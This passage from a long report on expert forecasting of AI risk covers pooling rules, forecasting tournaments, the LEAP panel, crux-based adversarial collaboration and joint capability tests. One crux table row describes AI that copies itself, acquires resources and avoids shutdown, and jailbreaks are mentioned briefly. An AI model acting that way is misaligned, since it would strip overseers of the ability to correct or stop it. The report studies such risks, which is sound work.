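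These rules can give very different answers. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another put it at 0.12% (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Suppose that a panel split evenly between those two figures:

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
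|---|---|---|
| Mean | (20% + 0.12%)/2 | 10.1% |
| Median | Midpoint of the two middle answers | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O* = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173 | 1.7% |
| Mean, with three-quarters of the weight on the lower group | 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.12% | 5.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with the same weights | *O* = 0.25^0.25 × 0.0012^0.75 ≈ 0.0046 | 0.5% |

No member of the panel believes any of these figures. A panel can produce a pooled number without any consensus, and a newspaper that reports "experts put the risk at 10%" would be describing a view that none of them holds.

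The choice of rule can also determine the decision. If safeguards are justified above a probability of 5%, the same expert opinions justify them under the simple mean but not under the geometric mean of odds. An organizer should therefore choose the rule before collecting the answers, and publish the individual answers along with the pooled result.

The mean makes sense if the two groups rely on incompatible theories and an outsider can't tell which is right. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance should end up at about 10%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts have made noisy estimates of the same thing, because it treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate of the odds alike. It is much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the mean is. If the lower group changed its answer from 0.12% to 0.012%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric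 pool would fall from 1.7% to about 0.5%. A single answer of zero would bring the geometric pool to zero, whatever the other experts answered.

Organizers often prefer the median because a few careless or extreme answers can't move it far, but when a panel is split, one person changing their answer can move it a lot. If 11 people answer 0.2% and 11 answer 20%, the median is 10.1%. If one person then switches from 0.2% to 20%, the median rises to 20%.

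Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to weight experts by testing them. In Cooke's method, also called the classical model, each expert first answers about ten "seed" questions whose answers the organizer knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall between the lowest and highest values about nine times out of ten. Such an expert has only about a 1 in 600 chance of being right on five or fewer of ten ranges, so an expert who does that badly is probably overconfident.

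The method gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well the true answers fit the stated ranges, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of these scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get a weight of zero, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

Many experts do badly on such tests. According to an article about the method on Knowledge (XXG), a site that copies Wikipedia, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the answers of all but 93 of 320 experts. That is a reason to test experts, but good seed questions about AI are hard to find. For a biology threshold, an organizer could use the unpublished results of earlier trials with novices. Questions about benchmark scores would be easier to get, but an expert might predict the scores well and still know little about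 what happens in a laboratory.

### A four-month tournament

Researchers can also pay people to be accurate and persuasive, and test whether debate leads them to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 forecasters (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and about half were superforecasters, generalists with a track record of accurate short-run forecasts.

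The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the second stage, in which they joined online groups of their own type, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. The organizers then merged the groups so that the two types could argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's written arguments. Participants could earn rewards for their own accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

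The two groups hardly converged on the largest risks. After months of structured debate, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about eight times lower. Averaging the forecasts would have hidden this disagreement.

Some of the short-run questions have now resolved, and the forecasters were too slow on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

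| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. If they count as a single outcome, an observer who initially trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts by roughly 3 to 1. If they had been independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

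Across all 38 resolved questions, however, which also cover climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups had expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants' forecasts, a large gain for such a simple step. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts that also supports pooling. Across four platforms, events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied, although the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas.

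In the tournament, however, the pooled forecasts did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. An organizer who asks experts about AI progress should probably show them the trend first and ask for reasons to depart from it.

Forecasters who did well on the short-run questions were also no more or less worried about extinction in the long run than the others, so Cooke-style weights based on these questions would have left that disagreement roughly unchanged. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

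### Forecasting biological risk

In a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters directly about a capability threshold. The respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI reached various capabilities.

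The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to measure how well human teams did. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

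The median forecast was therefore off by more than five years on a precise question with a clear score. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the human comparison because the experts had said that this capability would matter. Nobody could know that a model had caught up with virologists until somebody tested the virologists.

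But the conditional forecasts were still useful. Like the parties to an if-then commitment, the experts had said what a crossing would mean before they knew that one had happened. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts synthesize influenza, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

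The 1.5% figure may overstate the danger from a model that meets the condition early but is still weak in other ways. Experts who expected a capability after 2030 may have pictured a world in which AI was far better at everything else too. The institute could test this by asking the same experts again now.

It did survey people twice about the Active Site trial, and this time the forecasters expected too much of AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

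| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

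Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the experiment's results and each other's forecasts. The median forecast for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the middle half of the forecasts covered a notably narrower range. This is one of the few cases in which a panel on AI risk has measurably moved closer to agreement.

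The forecasters may have converged too much, since a single striking result can leave a panel more united and more confident than it should be. Half of them predicted that between 6% and 7.5% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. That is a very narrow range for models nobody had tried in the laboratory, and the later recount of the 2025 trial suggests that the newer models could fix some of the mistakes that held novices back.

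### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of these projects were one-off surveys. In 2025 the institute started a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey every month for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a typical sample of 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers), along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The survey ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025. The institute released the results on November 10, twelve weeks after the survey opened, which is fast for a survey of that size but slow for a decision about whether to release a model.

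According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP is meant to map the full range of views among experts and the public. A single pooled figure can't do that, because a forecast of 50% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the panel is confident the answer is yes and the other half is confident it is no. In the first case the panel needs more evidence, and in the second it needs to find out why its members read the evidence so differently.

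In Wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026), the panel returned to one of its original questions, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without negotiation.

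In Wave 8, the institute also used the panel as a judge by asking when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that agreement comes before 2100, the typical expert seems to think the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%.

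Questions about what other panelists will think are easy to misread. LEAP's first report described answers to one such question as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected the report after readers complained. A forecaster who predicts that 30% of the panel will say progress has been rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress.

Wave 9 shows how a forecasting question can exclude a relevant event. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.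 The question therefore stayed open, even though people learned a lot from the order about whether governments would intervene.

Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, covered the possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives and faster economic growth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The most relevant evidence for a threshold so far is a Wave 8 forecast about METR's time horizon. When the survey opened, AI could complete tasks about 1.5 hours long with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

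Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months would require doubling about every seven months, which was METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months would have led to about 6.4 hours. The typical panelist's forecast therefore followed the older, slower trend, although faster growth had been visible for more than a year.

### Does keeping score correct the errors?

A natural objection is that experts who keep underestimating AI shouldn't decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Todd (2026) gives more examples in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI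 and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd, a member of LEAP, also underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The usual reply is that we know about these errors only because people wrote down numbers that others could score. Scoring forecasts also helps people find the causes of their errors. Todd traced his to expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again, and to misjudging how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

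Scores can also reveal the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast AI progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At those rates, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take 16 to 18 months. Nobody could have calculated this correction from a vague warning that superintelligence was coming soon.

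The reply is right about revealing errors but only partly right about correcting them. By April 2026, LEAP's members had plenty of evidence that earlier forecasts had been too slow, yet their median forecast for the time horizon was too slow again. An organizer could adjust the pooled answer for this bias, but different questions would need different adjustments. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in the laboratory, and been about right in expecting little effect on GDP and employment so far. Applying the correction for benchmarks to a question about biological uplift could make the answer worse.

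Organizers may never be able to score some of the most important judgments. If experts say a model has a 20% chance of enabling an attack and the company then adds safeguards, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Organizers can partly get around this by asking experts to predict something they'll know soon, such as the result of the next trial with novices, and giving more weight to those who predict it well.

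Getting a pooled judgment quickly may soon be easier than finding forecasters who know enough to improve it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, a difference that could easily be chance. A pool of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Adding forecasters improves a pool only if they know something, and the same is presumably true of adding professors to a panel.

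The institute now also publishes forecasts from four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) appeared on September 11, one day after the forecasts were collected. Their median was a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from LEAP's experts on a similar question. Individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may provide far fewer than four independent opinions. One of them was GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator might reasonably hesitate to use a model's forecasts to judge the danger it poses.

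Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still need to test. Thresholds depend on these forecasts because a government wants to know how much the risk would rise if a model had a certain ability, and how much of that rise the safeguards would prevent.

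## Adversarial collaboration between skeptics and proponents

In an adversarial collaboration, skeptics and proponents together design tests or questions that could settle their disagreement. This is useful when a panel splits into two camps, because polling it again rarely explains the split. The two sides may still disagree at the end, but they should know what evidence would change whose mind. They can do much of this work before a contested model exists.

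### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he disliked the usual practice of researchers attacking each other's papers in print, with nobody conceding anything. Suppose a skeptic and a proponent disagree about whether a new model can help novices in a laboratory. They first agree on exactly what they dispute, and each describes the other's position until the other accepts the description. They then design a trial together. Before it starts, both write down what result they expect and what they would conclude from each possible result. A neutral arbiter chosen by both supervises the trial, keeps the data and rules on disputes. They publish the result together, whoever it favors, and add separate comments if they still disagree.

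Adversarial collaborators need a criterion in advance, as people who bet against each other do, but they also have to say what the result would mean, while bettors only have to agree on who wins.

Kahneman's own collaborations had mixed results. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, published experiments on how the wording of a problem affects people's mistakes about probability, but the two men still disagreed about what the results meant. His 2023 collaboration with Matthew Killingsworth was more successful. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Mellers again as arbiter, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and agreed that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. It helped that the question was narrow and that they already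 had the data.

That record seems fairly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. One participant in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, and Kahneman and Killingsworth found roughly the same.

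### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most detailed attempt to apply the method to AI. After its 2022 tournament failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together, some readers suspected that the discussion had been too shallow, or that the experts hadn't known the arguments well. In April and May 2023, the institute had a smaller group debate in much more depth for eight weeks, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

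Eleven participants were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group. The two sides debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

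The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended sessions where they could question AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum.

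The median skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so some of this small convergence came from the news rather than the debate.

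Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The skeptics stressed that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. The concerned participants stressed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that competition makes companies careless. But someone can summarize an argument well without seeing why others find it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

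The two groups agreed much more about the long run. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30% and 40%, respectively. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

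People who disagree enormously about the danger of AI can still agree about whether it will reach a very high level of capability. This is encouraging for capability thresholds, because a panel judging whether a model can do a particular task may not need to agree on what happens to humanity afterward.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent up to ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising ones and about an hour each on four more carefully drafted questions. For each, they estimated the probability that it would come true and what they would then think about the risk. The organizers calculated what each person would think if it didn't come true.

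The value of information, or VOI, measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn from a crux. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a certain wave of cyberattacks at 15%. If she would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3% after the attacks, the question of whether they will happen has no value to her, even if it sounds alarming.

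Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the crux. If a forecaster says *p* when the right probability is *q*, the expected loss in accuracy on a logarithmic scale is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

VOI is the average of this loss over the two ways the crux can turn out, where P(*U*|*C*) is the forecast for *U* if *C* comes true:

VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*))

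The project also expressed VOI as a percentage of its maximum, which is the VOI of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

The value of discrimination, or VOD, measures how much resolving a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). VOD is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the crux resolves. The two people usually also disagree about how likely the crux is, so the project pools their probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. A negative VOD means the crux is expected to increase their disagreement.

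An example with invented numbers shows how these measures behave:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the crux resolves | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 30% | 5% | |
| Risk if it comes true | 34% | 0.5% | 33.5 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 14% | 0.1% | 13.9 points |

Both forecasters are consistent, because the probability-weighted average of each one's possible future forecasts equals their present forecast (0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20% for the concerned forecaster, and 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.12% for the skeptic). The crux has 4.9% of the maximum possible value for the concerned forecaster and 2.0% for the skeptic.

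If the crux comes true, both forecasters become more worried, but the gap between them grows from about 20 points to 33.5. Shared evidence therefore need not bring agreement, even when both people interpret it honestly and move in the same direction. They do converge if measured by ratio, because the skeptic's estimate rises more in proportion. The concerned forecaster's estimate is 167 times the skeptic's before the crux resolves and 68 times afterward.

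The wider gap may not matter for a decision. If safeguards are justified when the risk exceeds 0.3%, a positive result would lead the skeptic to support them, as the concerned forecaster already does.

This crux would still score as excellent on the project's measure. The pooled chance that it comes true is about 13%, so the expected gap afterward is about 16.5 points, and on the logarithmic scale the disagreement shrinks by about 23%. But the expected gap depends heavily on whose probability one uses. It is 14.9 points with the skeptic's 5% and 19.8 points, almost no change, with the concerned forecaster's 30%. Forecasters who expect to change their minds in a particular direction should change them now. So most of the expected convergence comes from the skeptic's confidence that the crux won't come true and that the concerned forecaster will become less concerned.

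### The strongest cruxes

Few of the project's real cruxes came close to this. The table gives each group's median probability for some of them and the effect on disagreement for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

| What would have to happen by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Falls 5.4% |
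| A robot follows written instructions to build a complex model car | 20% | 5% | Falls 2.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | Falls 2.1% |
| The computing needed to match the best AI on a major benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | Falls 1.4% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | Rises 1.6% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | Rises 7.1% |
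| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | Rises 10.3% |

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting two slightly different versions. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic, "Blake", who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, "Yael", who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the three abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%. If it didn't, Blake's would barely change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. On average, their disagreement would shrink by 5.35% on the logarithmic scale, which they translate into 1.22 points of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

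As in the invented example, the gap would widen if the crux came true. Blake and Yael would probably move closer together only because several more years without these abilities would reassure Yael.

The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much any crux can be expected to change their forecasts. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts has to be 0.1%. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of. The organizers didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes came true together, which might change a skeptic's forecast considerably.

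Two popular topics, US economic growth above 4% a year and mandatory government testing of AI models, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. For each side, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The question of whether prominent alignment researchers will become less worried widens the gap between the groups, because the median skeptic wouldn't move at all if they did. A panel of experts whom only one side trusts may therefore do little to persuade the other, even if it judges the evidence correctly.

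At least one crux has now come true. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two lists, the Millennium Prize problems and David Hilbert's list from 1900. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

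A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers is to judge the 2023 question, but they should find little to argue about. The participants had expected the event to make almost no difference to their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would put it at 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, so a success in mathematics would leave that person slightly less worried. Williams asks in his subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, but the participants' 2023 forecasts suggest it is a weak warning sign.

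They might answer differently now, because they were asked what they would think if AI solved such a problem at any time before 2030. Many probably pictured a success near the deadline. A proof in 2026 is stronger evidence of rapid progress than one in 2029, so a crux should specify how much people would update for different dates.

### Where AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree

Two widely read works from April 2025 gave skeptics and proponents a more recent reason to talk. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and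 predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, instead drafted a list of points they agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on November 12 in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

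The text has eleven points. Both sides call AI alignment unsolved, support independent audits, and think AI shouldn't control critical systems. They want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company. They also agree that "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, while Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it soon.

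Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, so a high score won't settle their argument. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system can beat experts on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller. A useful joint test would therefore have to measure that gap, for example by giving the same AI system a benchmark task and a month of a real employee's work.

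The agreement also shows that skeptics and proponents can share a mistaken forecast. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science, Claude's unaided work on 3-SAT proved them wrong within a year. An official who had treated the joint text as a safe middle position would have been unprepared for what happened in autumn 2026.

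Both sides also predicted that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because the remaining parts would become bottlenecks. A year later, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The joint text gave no number for a dramatic speedup, so readers can disagree about whether a doubling of the pace counts as one, and therefore about whether the prediction failed.

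In a passage quoted in the joint text, Kapoor and Narayanan say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. But they expect real-world bottlenecks to stop such a process from producing superintelligence. For this to be a usable crux, they would need to say how much acceleration, over how long, would change their minds. Both sides said they were working together on metrics that could distinguish between the two futures they predict.

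### Designing capability tests together

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined a larger group that tests AI on real tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the project, called CRUX. The paper's 18 authors include Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first test, an AI agent published an iPhone app.

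Publishing an app requires an agent to deal with a real company's rules and software, which benchmarks usually leave out. People with different expectations can also look at the same record of what the agent did and where it needed help. But one success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and publishing an app is much easier than attracting users. One question from 2023 required five apps written solely by AI to reach Apple's top ten and five AI-written review articles to appear in good journals. Even that question had no value to the median skeptic or the median concerned participant.

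By the end of July, the project had moved on to AI research. Its researchers identified five ways agents failed at a research task, and saw the same failures when they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. OpenAI had released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September. A joint test can go out of date almost as quickly as a company's own tests, so the researchers need to be able to rerun it quickly.

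CRUX is probably better described as a collaboration among people with varied views than as a full adversarial collaboration. None of the *AI 2027* authors is on the paper. A stricter version would include them, have both camps predict each test's result, and ask both what they would conclude from a success or a failure.

### When fixed predictions don't end the dispute

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, used the full procedure to test two theories of consciousness, at much greater expense. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex plays a large part in this. Supporters of both theories agreed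 on experiments and predictions in advance, and other researchers collected the data from 256 people.

Some of each theory's predictions failed. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronized activity at the back of the brain while a person saw an image, but the researchers didn't find it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, but the burst at disappearance was mostly missing. Supporters of each theory defended it anyway. A few months after the consortium presented its results in June 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Nature* published the full study in April 2025, about seven years after planning began.

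A failed prediction rarely refutes a theory by itself, because researchers need extra assumptions to derive the prediction and can blame those assumptions afterward. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration called INTREPID, describes a related problem. When theories explain different things, some can make a prediction about a shared experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters make it with little confidence. Searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to peripheral questions.

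A proponent whose AI model fails a test can blame poor elicitation, and a skeptic whose prediction fails can say the task was too tidy. Some of these excuses will be correct. Cogitate suggests that opponents should list the acceptable excuses before the test and decide how to check them, for example by letting the proponent choose the prompts and the skeptic choose the tasks.

Experts can judge whether AI has crossed a capability threshold without a correct theory of intelligence. Two people with incompatible theories can agree that 30% of novices finished a task with the model and 10% without it. Adversarial collaboration should therefore work better for thresholds than it has for consciousness or extinction, provided the participants discuss long-term consequences separately.

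### Too slow, or ready in advance?

Experts who begin an adversarial collaboration only after a contested model appears will usually finish too late. The 2023 project took two months and, if the median hours are typical, about 1,200 hours of participants' time. The report came out in March 2024, eleven months after the project began. At the recent four-month doubling time, task length would grow nearly sevenfold in that period. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the report, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in December 2025. Even the short *Common Ground* text came out four months after the workshop.

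However, much of this work doesn't depend on the model. Opponents can choose the arbiter, design the trial and write down their conditional forecasts a year early. When a model arrives, they only have to run the trial and look up what they said they would conclude.

Suppose a proponent thinks there is a 60% chance that the next major model will give novices substantial help in a laboratory, and a skeptic says 10%. They agree that their trial would detect such a model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a weaker one 10% of the time. A positive result is eight times as likely if the model helps that much than if it doesn't, so each should multiply their odds by eight. After a negative result, they should multiply their odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

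| | Proponent | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| After one positive result | 92% | 47% | 45 points |
| After two independent positive results | 99% | 88% | 11 points |
| After one negative result | 25% | 2% | 23 points |

One positive trial barely narrows the gap, but it raises the skeptic's estimate from 10% to 47%, which may be enough to change what the skeptic recommends. Two positive trials bring them close to agreement. These results assume that the two agree on the trial's error rates, and participants in the 2023 project never had to reach that kind of agreement for their cruxes. If the two can't agree, they should work on the error rates first, perhaps by running the trial on an older model whose abilities they don't dispute.

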